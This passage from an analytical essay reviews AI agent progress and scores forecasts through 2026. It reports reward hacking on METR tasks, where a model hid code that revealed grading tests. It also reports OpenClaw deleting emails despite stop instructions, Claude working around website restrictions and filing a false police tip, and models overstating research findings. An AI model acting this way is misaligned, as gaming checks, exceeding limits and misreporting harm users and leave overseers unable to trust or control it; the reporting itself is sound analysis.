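METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. Those ten took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. The estimates probably understate the speedup because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks in case they were assigned to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which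 probably added to the problem. It concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it could not tell from its data by how much.

### Adoption by companies

In the first trial, even the people doing the work misjudged whether they were faster or slower, which is a reason for caution about companies' own reports of what agents did for them. Whether they use agents at all is a simpler question for companies to answer. *2025 was the year of agentic AI. How did we do?* (Kell, 2025) reports that the consulting firm Deloitte found 30% of organisations were exploring agents and 11% were using them in regular operations, not just in trials. McKinsey, another consulting firm, said that 88% of the companies it studied used AI in at least one part of the business, but that figure includes chatbots and other tools.

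Salesforce had closed 18,000 deals for its agent product since October 2024, but investors had hoped for faster growth. When the company put an agent on its own support website, customers asked questions it could not answer, and some replies took too long. After improvements, the agent had handled more than two million interactions, though Kell does not report how many solved the customer's problem.

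The bank Capital One made the most specific claim about results. It said that the agent it built for car dealers, which answers buyers' questions and arranges test drives, was 55% more successful at turning enquiries into sales. A dealer who had sold cars to 20 of every 100 people who enquired would then sell to 31. That would be a real change in output, but the bank did not explain what it had compared the agent with. It had also deliberately chosen a low-risk job. The property company JLL used an agent for a similarly narrow job, adjusting a building's temperature after a tenant complained.

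Companies had therefore found bounded jobs for agents, but there was little independent evidence by December that agents had changed what companies produced.

### Newport's and Willison's verdicts

Newport looked back at the forecasts by Altman, Weil and Benioff and concluded that "none of that ended up happening." In his view, agents had not joined the workforce, products such as ChatGPT agent fell "laughably short" of taking over major parts of people's jobs, and nobody yet knew how to build the digital employees the industry had promised.

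At the start of 2025, Willison predicted that agents would not happen. In his end-of-year review, he called himself "half right". The science-fiction assistant that does anything its user asks had not appeared, he wrote, but systems that do work through a series of tool calls "are here", and he found them extraordinarily useful.

Newport and Willison agreed about most of the facts. Newport called coding agents impressively adept, and Willison still considered replacing staff with language models science fiction. They disagreed mainly about what counted as an agent. Newport, like Karpathy, expected an agent to take on projects as an employee would, so the 2.5% result on the Remote Labor Index was nearly conclusive evidence that agents had fallen short in 2025. Willison defined agents as tools in a loop that did useful work, and Claude Code met that definition.

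Part of the disagreement was about dates. Claude Code came out in February 2025 and the server version of Codex in May, but Newport wrote that they had become good at programming "in previous years". He judged 2025 by whether that skill had spread to other work, and so left out the year's biggest success.

Newport also wrote that no equivalent of these products had appeared for other kinds of work, which was true of spreadsheets, bookings and most office work. In his review, Willison names search as a partial exception. Early in the year, "deep research" products spent 15 minutes or more gathering sources for a report, and by the end of the year GPT-5 could produce comparable reports much faster.

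Developers might still be able to build such agents. Xu and colleagues suspected that agents did better at programming partly because developers had focused on it and because so much code is public, whereas companies keep their financial and administrative records private. If so, developers could close some of the gap by creating practice tasks for office work, though they would also need a reliable way to check the results.

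## Agents from December 2025 to December 2026

On 26 February 2026, four months after telling Patel that agents did not work, Andrej Karpathy wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He allowed for "a number of asterisks", but he thought the newer models produced much better code and stayed coherent and persisted through long jobs.

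Karpathy had named the models a few weeks earlier, in a post covered by The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He wrote that Claude and Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December. In November he had done about 80% of his coding by hand and left 20% to agents, and by December the proportions had reversed. He guessed that a double-digit percentage of engineers were going through something similar.

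He had changed his mind about programming, where agents had been little help to him in the autumn, but The Decoder went too far in calling this a complete reversal. In October he had been explaining why agents could not yet replace employees, and in the new post he still complained that they fell short at things a colleague does. He wrote that the models made wrong assumptions and built on them, did not ask when confused, did not object to bad ideas, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

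METR's measurements show no leap in December to match his experience. GPT-5.2, released that month, had a time horizon only about an hour longer than that of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November. But gradual improvement can change people's habits suddenly. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time, and the programmer does the job by hand whenever it fails, delegating takes 62 minutes on average. If it succeeds 60% of the time, delegating takes 44 minutes. That improvement would justify a programmer's switch from doing all such jobs by hand to delegating all of them.

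### Time horizons in 2026

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on the organisation's work, gives these readings from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026. They use the enlarged set of 228 tasks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
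| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

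METR describes the last 50% reading only as "at least 16 hours", because it considers anything higher unreliable with these tasks.

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours. It lowered the estimate to 12 after finding in March that its fitting procedure had penalized steep curves. Such a penalty has a large effect on the estimate for a strong model, because most of the tasks are much shorter than the model's horizon. The data therefore determine the left side of the curve, and the point where it falls to 50% depends on its slope. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. A curve through that point as steep as GPT-5's would reach 50% at about six hours instead of 12.

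The same sensitivity means that a better record can lower the 50% horizon. When METR replaced every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Without the failures on short tasks, the fitted curve could stay high up to longer task lengths and then drop more steeply. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, so anyone deciding what to give an agent would have been right to prefer the altered model.

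More long tasks would help. Only five of the 228 take a person 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and others it can't to bracket the model's ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, which left little to set an upper limit. Its horizon also dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks it had published, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public research-engineering problems. Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

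The human completion times for the longest tasks are also uncertain. Paying professionals to spend days on a task is expensive, so METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Where METR could compare such estimates with measured times, 80% were within a factor of four. Some tasks therefore count among the longest only because somebody overestimated their times, which makes the best models look better than they are. One rough correction lowered the time horizons of leading models by about 30%, although METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

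The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. In METR's current fit, horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take humans through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

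Some doublings are harder than others, however, even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the growth after GPT-4 was in this easier range, which agents had already passed by late 2025.

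### Successes that were not real

METR's scoring programs sometimes accept a run in which the model cheated. According to Metavert's summary, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) classified at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then check.

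By June, METR (2026) had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had run in its standard scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade the final one. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

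Such cheating is an expected result of reinforcement learning on tasks, which strengthens whatever behaviour the scoring program accepts. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, according to METR. Cheating distorts measurements, and it also affects users. Someone who gives an agent two days' work and relies on automatic tests to check it may get back code that passes the tests without doing the job.

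METR updated its measure in November, adding much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment was also the first author of the 2023 study in which no agent could set up a Bitcoin wallet. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays an account in The Information, a technology publication, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months.

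This was faster than Ajeya Cotra, a well-informed forecaster who has since joined METR as a researcher, had expected. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed roughly 40. By 5 March, Cotra already thought this forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). A working week is about 40 hours, so the year ended near the top of the range Cotra gave in January.

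### Freelance projects and a Millennium Prize problem

METR's tasks are mostly software with automatic marking, so the year's results on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge whole freelance projects, are in some ways more impressive. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high effort setting, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The best score 13 months earlier was 2.5%, or six of 240 projects, compared with about 99 for Fable 5.2.

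Agents had therefore not quite passed the 50% threshold for professional projects, but one more improvement as large as the gap between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would take them over it. Epoch AI had found that the recent acceleration in AI was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The freelance index includes architecture, design and video, where an agent has no test to run, and its results suggest that much of the progress reached other work as well.

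Autonomy still came later to freelance work than to software tasks. GPT-6 Astra could do week-long software tasks about half the time, but it completed only a fifth of freelance projects with a median length of 11.5 hours. As with GPT-5 the year before, the kind of work and how strictly it was judged must account for much of the difference.

Mathematics is at the opposite extreme, because a program can check every line of a proof. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). The agents proved that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

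Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours do 880,000 agent-hours of work, which would take a single agent about a century of running nonstop. Without checks, a job on this scale would almost certainly fail, because even at 99.9% reliability per step, an argument of 10,000 steps would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. But an agent with a proof checker can retry a faulty step until it passes, and other agents need not build on the error in the meantime.

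The agents' share in the idea is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, but the answer would affect how much credit the agents deserve for choosing the approach.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw was the nearest thing to a second AutoGPT. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It is a free scaffold that runs on the user's own computer and calls a model such as Claude or GPT in a loop, with access to files, a web browser and a command line. Users send it instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It stores its memory in plain text files. It also starts by itself at regular intervals to check for tasks, whereas AutoGPT ran only when somebody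 started it.

OpenClaw spread even faster than AutoGPT had. It had nearly 250,000 GitHub stars by early March 2026, less than four months after its release, while AutoGPT took more than six months to reach 150,000. Stars are still a poor measure of use, but unlike AutoGPT, OpenClaw could often do what its users asked, such as sorting email or changing a calendar. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February.

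The basic design had changed much less than the model. This supports the people who argued in 2023 that the model was the main obstacle, but tools and memory had also improved, so the comparison does not isolate the model's effect.

More capable agents could also do more damage. In February, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete or archive, and told it not to act without approval. It had worked well on a small test inbox, but on the real one it began deleting messages. It continued after Yue told it by phone to stop, and halted only when Yue ran to the computer. Yue said the large inbox had filled the context window, so the scaffold summarised the record and left out the instruction to wait. AutoGPT's helpers could lose a user's rule in a similar way, but the worst result for Piltch was an incorrect privacy policy on an unpublished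 website.

Outsiders also took advantage of OpenClaw's access. Its users can install "skills", or instructions for particular jobs, from a public directory. That same month, the security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills and found that 341 were malicious. The 2023 agent ChaosGPT had an openly hostile goal and no restrictions, but it only posted two tweets.

### Open-ended work

Agents were much weaker when nobody could specify in advance what a good result would look like. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers had not yet been published. Unlike typical agents in 2023, these operated the software well, and they did all the engineering. But the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

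Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) measured a similar gap. Epoch AI asked models to invent a method of training AI as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are little evidence of an ability to invent one.

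The write-ups resemble AutoGPT's report on its imaginary user feedback, but this time the experiments were real and the exaggeration was presumably harder to spot. Someone who delegates research for lack of time may also be too busy to find out that a claimed improvement is mostly noise.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement in METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's staff design evaluations themselves, so they had high standards, but they were also the people such an agent would work for.

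*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test closer to Karpathy's idea of an employee, in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even Fable 5.2, which had just scored 41.3% on freelance projects. Unlike a freelancer, who receives a complete brief and delivers a product to a stranger, an employee has to know what the organisation already does and which details its readers will care about.

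The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such gaps make the time-horizon charts badly misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares the charts with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own research work. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave September's best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes.

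The ratio of 133 is exaggerated because it compares the frontier with whichever model OpenAI had measured. When Naam matches the models, the ratio falls to 33. The benchmark figure is also converted from a general capability index rather than measured by METR. METR's highest published 80% horizon, 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, is about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. If OpenAI based its task lengths on staff who knew the work, familiarity could explain much of that gap, since METR's own maintainers had been 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors. Even so, someone deciding what to delegate inside a company would do better to plan around OpenAI's figure than around the charts.

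### Unintended actions on real websites

The persistence that helps an agent fix bugs is dangerous when it leads the agent to bypass rules. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes cases where Claude acted on real websites without anyone intending it to, including some sites that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

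In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times (both October 2026).

Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The tenacity that Karpathy admired probably contributed to these incidents. If AutoGPT had been unable to submit a form, it would usually have repeated the same command until somebody stopped it.

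### Developer speed and company output

By February 2026 METR thought AI was speeding developers up, but its trials could not measure by how much, partly because many developers refused to work without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that many developers now ran agents on several tasks at once, which makes time per task an unreliable measure. A programmer who used to do three one-hour tasks in a row might now run all three at once and finish in two hours. Each task would seem to take twice as long, although the programmer had saved an hour.

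By November METR had piloted a way to avoid the refusals by giving everyone AI and varying the model. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent up to eight hours making a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. That is a large gain from a few months of model development, but it comes from one small pilot and from a task with a clear score, which is where agents do best.

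AI companies are the most likely to have passed the company output threshold, since they write a lot of code and get the best models first. Newsroom America reports that METR found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

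The best evidence from early 2026 shows that AI had hardly any effect on ordinary companies. In *Firm Data on AI* (February 2026), Nicholas Bloom, Steven Davis and other economists surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. Most of that period came before the coding agents Karpathy was describing, and the survey covered every kind of AI. The executives expected AI to have a larger but still small effect over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and reducing employment by 0.7%.

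## The forecasts scored

By December 2026, most of the dates that forecasters named for the arrival of agents have passed, though a few forecasts run until 2028 or later. Five rules put believers and sceptics on the same footing:

1. Take the claim as the forecaster worded it, hedges included, whatever the headlines made of it.
2. Name the threshold of arrival it implies: use, bounded tasks, professional projects or company output.
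3. Judge it at its own date. "In 2025" runs to the end of December 2025, and "within a year" runs for twelve months from publication.
4. Record separately how late the event came and whether the forecaster's reason held up.
5. Leave a forecast open until its date, even if the forecaster has withdrawn it.

A forecast with two parts is only partly right if one of them fails. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, scores its own predictions the same way. It gave only a partial mark to its prediction about the American backlash against data centres. Opposition to data centres became a campaign issue, but the prediction also included an effect on the 2026 election results.

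These rules put long-range sceptics at a disadvantage, because a forecast that something will not happen before 2030 can be proved wrong at any time before then but cannot be proved right until 2030.

| Forecast (threshold) | Due | Verdict | Delay | Did the stated reason hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siqi Chen: GPT-5 will be AGI (beyond all four) | December 2023 | Premature | GPT-5 came out 20 months later and was not AGI | Partly: better models did make the loop work better |
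| Herd: an internet full of bots doing things (use) | April 2024 | Premature | 1½ to 2 years | Mostly not: the loop did not supply the missing reasoning |
| Mowshowitz: AutoGPT stays limited and overhyped (bounded tasks) | "Short term" | Right | – | Yes: users had few results to show |
| Mowshowitz: the best agents do bounded tasks, with people checking (bounded tasks) | "Relatively soon" | Right about the form, vague about the time | – | Yes: agents did best with familiar kinds of task |
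| Mowshowitz: office assistants overshadow agents (use) | "A good while" | Probably right up to 2025 | – | Plausible: most people prefer tools they think are safe |
| Mowshowitz: economically important effects (company output) | About April 2024 | Premature | About 1½ years, if sales of coding agents count | Yes: agents needed better models |
| Mowshowitz: an agent that nobody can shut down (use) | End of 2023 | Premature | No clear case yet | Partly: people did give agents reckless goals |
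| Mowshowitz: chatbots start agents on request (use) | None | Right | Happened by July 2025 | – |
| Mowshowitz: prompt injection becomes a major problem (use) | None | Right | Clear by early 2026 | Yes: agents follow instructions in text they read |
| Mowshowitz: growing losses of money, and a widely used system unfit for release (use) | None | Second part arguable, first unproven | – | – |
| Mowshowitz: much more robust agents with GPT-5 (bounded tasks) | August 2025, when GPT-5 came out | Right | None | Yes |
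| Constantin: no machine that robustly pursues its own goals (beyond all four) | End of 2029, "likely" 2039 | Open, though withdrawn | – | Partly wrong: investors did fund unusual approaches |
| LeCun: language models have a very short shelf life (bounded tasks) | None | Wrong so far | – | No, where agents can check their work |
| Suleyman: an agent turns $100,000 into $1 million (professional projects) | July 2025 at the earliest | Open | Unpassed in January 2026 | Largely: reinforcement learning mattered |
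| Gates: everyone online can have a capable assistant (bounded tasks) | November 2028 | Open | – | Too early to tell |
| Norvig: agents make bookings and plan trips (bounded tasks) | End of 2024 | Premature | At least a year | – |
| Aschenbrenner: a drop-in remote worker (professional projects) | End of 2027 | Open | – | Yes for training, less so for long context |
| Altman: the first agents may change companies' output (company output) | End of 2025 | Not refuted as worded; event unproven | Perhaps ten months, at AI companies | – |
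| Brockman: 2025 is the year of agents (use) | End of 2025 | Right | None | – |
| Weil: ChatGPT fills in forms and books tables (bounded tasks) | End of 2025 | Partly right | Unclear | – |
| Benioff: a billion agents (use) | September 2025, later January 2026 | Impossible to score without a unit | – | – |
| Willison: agents will not happen (use) | End of 2025 | Half right, by his own account | – | – |
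| Marcus: agents unreliable outside narrow uses (bounded tasks) | End of 2025 | Right | – | Unproven |
| Marcus: AI replaces under 10% of the workforce (company output) | End of 2025 | Right | – | – |
| Marcus: only demos (use) | End of 2025 | Wrong | – | No, for coding |
| Marcus: no reliable general agents, "probably" (professional projects) | End of 2029 | Open | – | Too early to tell |
| Karpathy: a decade until agents can be employees (professional projects) | October 2035 | Open | – | Too early to tell |

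Mowshowitz's forecast about language-model characters in games concerns entertainment and has no bearing on the four thresholds.

Whether a forecast got the date right had surprisingly little to do with whether it got the cause right. Suleyman recognised the importance of reinforcement learning well before o1, yet the earliest date he gave passed without a success. Marcus was right that agents would be unreliable in 2025, but his reason, that language models only mimic words, would have been a poor basis for predicting what coding agents did over the next twelve months.

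Mowshowitz's forecast was more accurate when he tied it to a model than when he tied it to a date. He allowed a year for economic effects, but there had been little effect by the end of that year, in April 2024. The model he named, GPT-4.5, came out in February 2025, the same month as Claude Code, the first agent with large sales.

### Altman's "may"

No outcome could prove Altman's sentence false, because he wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce. One way to score such a hedge is to assign it a probability and apply the Brier score, a standard measure in forecasting tournaments. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the event did not happen in 2025, Altman scores 0.11 if "may" meant a one-in-three chance and 0.64 if it meant four in five. VentureBeat's version,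 in which agents "will" join the workforce, scores 1, the worst possible, if "will" is read as certainty. Because Altman never gave a probability, his forecast is not counted as a miss and gets no credit.

It is also unclear whether the event happened even at the AI developers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reports that Anthropic's technical staff gave a median estimate that AI had doubled their coding speed. But staff estimates are weak evidence, because the programmers in METR's first trial had misjudged even whether AI made them faster. The AI Futures Project adds that faster coding speeds up AI research much less, because researchers still have to wait for computing power. In October 2026, METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If that is right and nothing earlier counts, the delay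 was about ten months.

### Success in coding only

Several forecasts were right about coding and wrong about most other work. Success in coding is not enough to confirm a forecast about agents in general, but it is enough to refute a forecast that no kind of agent would succeed. Marcus's forecast of "only demos" was therefore wrong. Claude Code's sales were already running at more than $500 million a year by 2 September 2025, more than customers would pay for a demo. His forecast about reliability has not been refuted, because he made an exception for narrow uses and coding can reasonably count as one.

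Weil's forecast about errands is harder to judge. By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, the best score on the desktop benchmark OSWorld had reached 72.6%, about the human score. That nominally passes the threshold for bounded tasks. But it was the best score by any system, and Weil was talking about ChatGPT. Agents can also do much of OSWorld by typing commands instead of using the graphical interface, and the benchmark's makers had changed most of the tasks in July. The AI Futures Project found that personal assistants such as ChatGPT agent had struggled to attract many users. ChatGPT could run some errands in 2025, but there is little sign that people could rely on it to run them.

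The gap between coding and other work also matters for the open forecasts. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes demonstrations in early 2026 of agents completing software tasks that would take people months or years. But when Epoch AI later tested models on its own work, none met the standard it expects of an employee. Aschenbrenner and Karpathy both forecast agents that could replace an employee, so success at software tasks alone should not settle either forecast.

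Aschenbrenner's date is also ambiguous. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes him as calling it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's work "by 2027". "By 2027" might mean the end of 2027, as the table assumes, or the beginning, which is less than four weeks away. If he meant the beginning, his forecast will almost certainly be wrong, since the best agent still fails at more than half of freelance projects.

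### Two sceptical forecasts without a clear test

Constantin withdrew the argument of her 2023 essay after seeing what investors would fund. She had thought AI-trained industrial robots made no business sense, but then the robotics company Figure AI raised $675 million from backers including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Her forecast still counts, since otherwise forecasters could improve their records by withdrawing forecasts that were going badly. But it may be impossible to score even in 2029. She was asking for a machine that keeps its goal when its understanding of the world changes, and no agent benchmark tests this directly. An agent that finishes a week-long software task has kept to a goal for a long time, but someone else chose the goal and wrote the tests.

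LeCun's forecast has no date, but "very short shelf life" implies that the models would soon be obsolete, and three and a half years later companies are building their best agents on the models he was describing. His other claim, that these models are "doomed", could come true decades later. If a different architecture replaced them in 2040, he could say he had been right, but the forecast would not have helped anyone deciding in 2023 whether agents would soon be useful.

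### Forecasts with numbers

*AI 2027* included enough figures for its team to check its predicted pace as well as its story. They gave each 2025 prediction a multiplier, where 1 means progress was on schedule and 0.5 means it was half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had a leading company reaching $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation by October, after six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

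Overall, the AI Futures Project put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a development due in 12 months would take about 18. The separate results varied a good deal:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 SWE-bench problems, the scenario expected 85% by mid-2025. The best model scored 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
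- AI sped up AI research less than predicted. The group explained in a reply to a reader that it had set its starting estimate before METR published its trial of experienced developers, and that the estimate was too high.

The group judged most of its descriptions of agents accurate, including those of unreliable personal assistants and more useful coding agents. It thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than it had expected.

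Dividing the remaining schedule by 0.65 moves the scenario's rapid takeoff, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence, from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Soon afterwards, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that agentic coding had progressed faster than expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

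The AI Digest survey gives a wider sample. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains that 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through, which raised the starting point on two of the benchmarks. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
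|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, where 1 is a human expert's standard) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
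| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results well but badly underestimated revenue. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure that was months out of date. The correct starting figure was about $6.4 billion. Some participants tripled the old figure, but tripling the correct one would have given $19.2 billion, still more than a third below actual revenue.

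Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of these ranges should have contained the answer. For SWE-bench Verified 87% did, but for revenue only 58% did. Most participants expected AI to transform the world within about 15 years, but they still underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

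Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey and made much the same mistakes. In a January 2026 review, Cotra reported having been somewhat too optimistic about most benchmarks and having greatly underestimated revenue, with a forecast of $17 billion. The review also contained the 24-hour time-horizon forecast that Cotra soon found too low.

In the March post about that mistake, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra pointed to Claude Opus 4.6's results on METR's software tasks. METR estimated that 19 of the tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of those at least once and four reliably. Cotra no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

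One reason was that long jobs are easier to divide than short ones. Debugging a single failing test can't usefully be shared, but a month's work on a shop's website can be split into parts such as the checkout page and the stock list. If most year-long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an agent that can do two weeks' work might handle projects of almost any length, with other agents planning and keeping records.

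The result so far lies between Cotra's two forecasts. If the best models can now do tasks of about 40 hours, or a working week, the January forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7 and the March forecast was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. At a doubling time of about four months, January's was about three months behind events and March's more than five months ahead. Cotra seems to have overcorrected, though these figures are rough, partly because METR has since changed its tasks.

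Cotra also listed things that AI would probably still be unable to do by the end of 2026, including writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The Navier–Stokes proof was well beyond that standard, but the origin of its method is disputed, so it may not count as "from scratch".

A broader panel was also too cautious. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, that asked panelists to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among AI experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

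### How the errors compare

The numerical forecasts were usually off by months and the slogans by years. The busy bots Herd expected in 12 months took at least 29, if Claude Code's sales in September 2025 mark their arrival. That is about 40% of the predicted pace, compared with 65% for *AI 2027*. The estimate is generous to Herd, because the forecast set no figure to reach and a stricter reader could choose a later date.

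The errors also went in different directions. The premature slogans were too optimistic by definition, while the numerical forecasts for 2025 were mixed. By early 2026 the numerical forecasts were mostly too low. Forecasters had good reason to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, argued that horizons had been doubling every three and a half months because companies were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which they could not keep up for long. Starting from five hours, horizons would reach about 54 hours after a year at that rate, or about 16 hours at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. A working week is much closer to the first figure.

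Forecasting a benchmark score was easier than forecasting a useful agent, because forecasters had a starting value, a recent trend and a scoring rule, and did not have to ask whether an office would trust the result. Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists expect, but more useful only as fast as the pessimists expect. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, except for the revenue. But the revenue does not show that agents finished their tasks, because the three companies also sell chatbots, and customers may pay for help they then have to correct.

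### The selection problem

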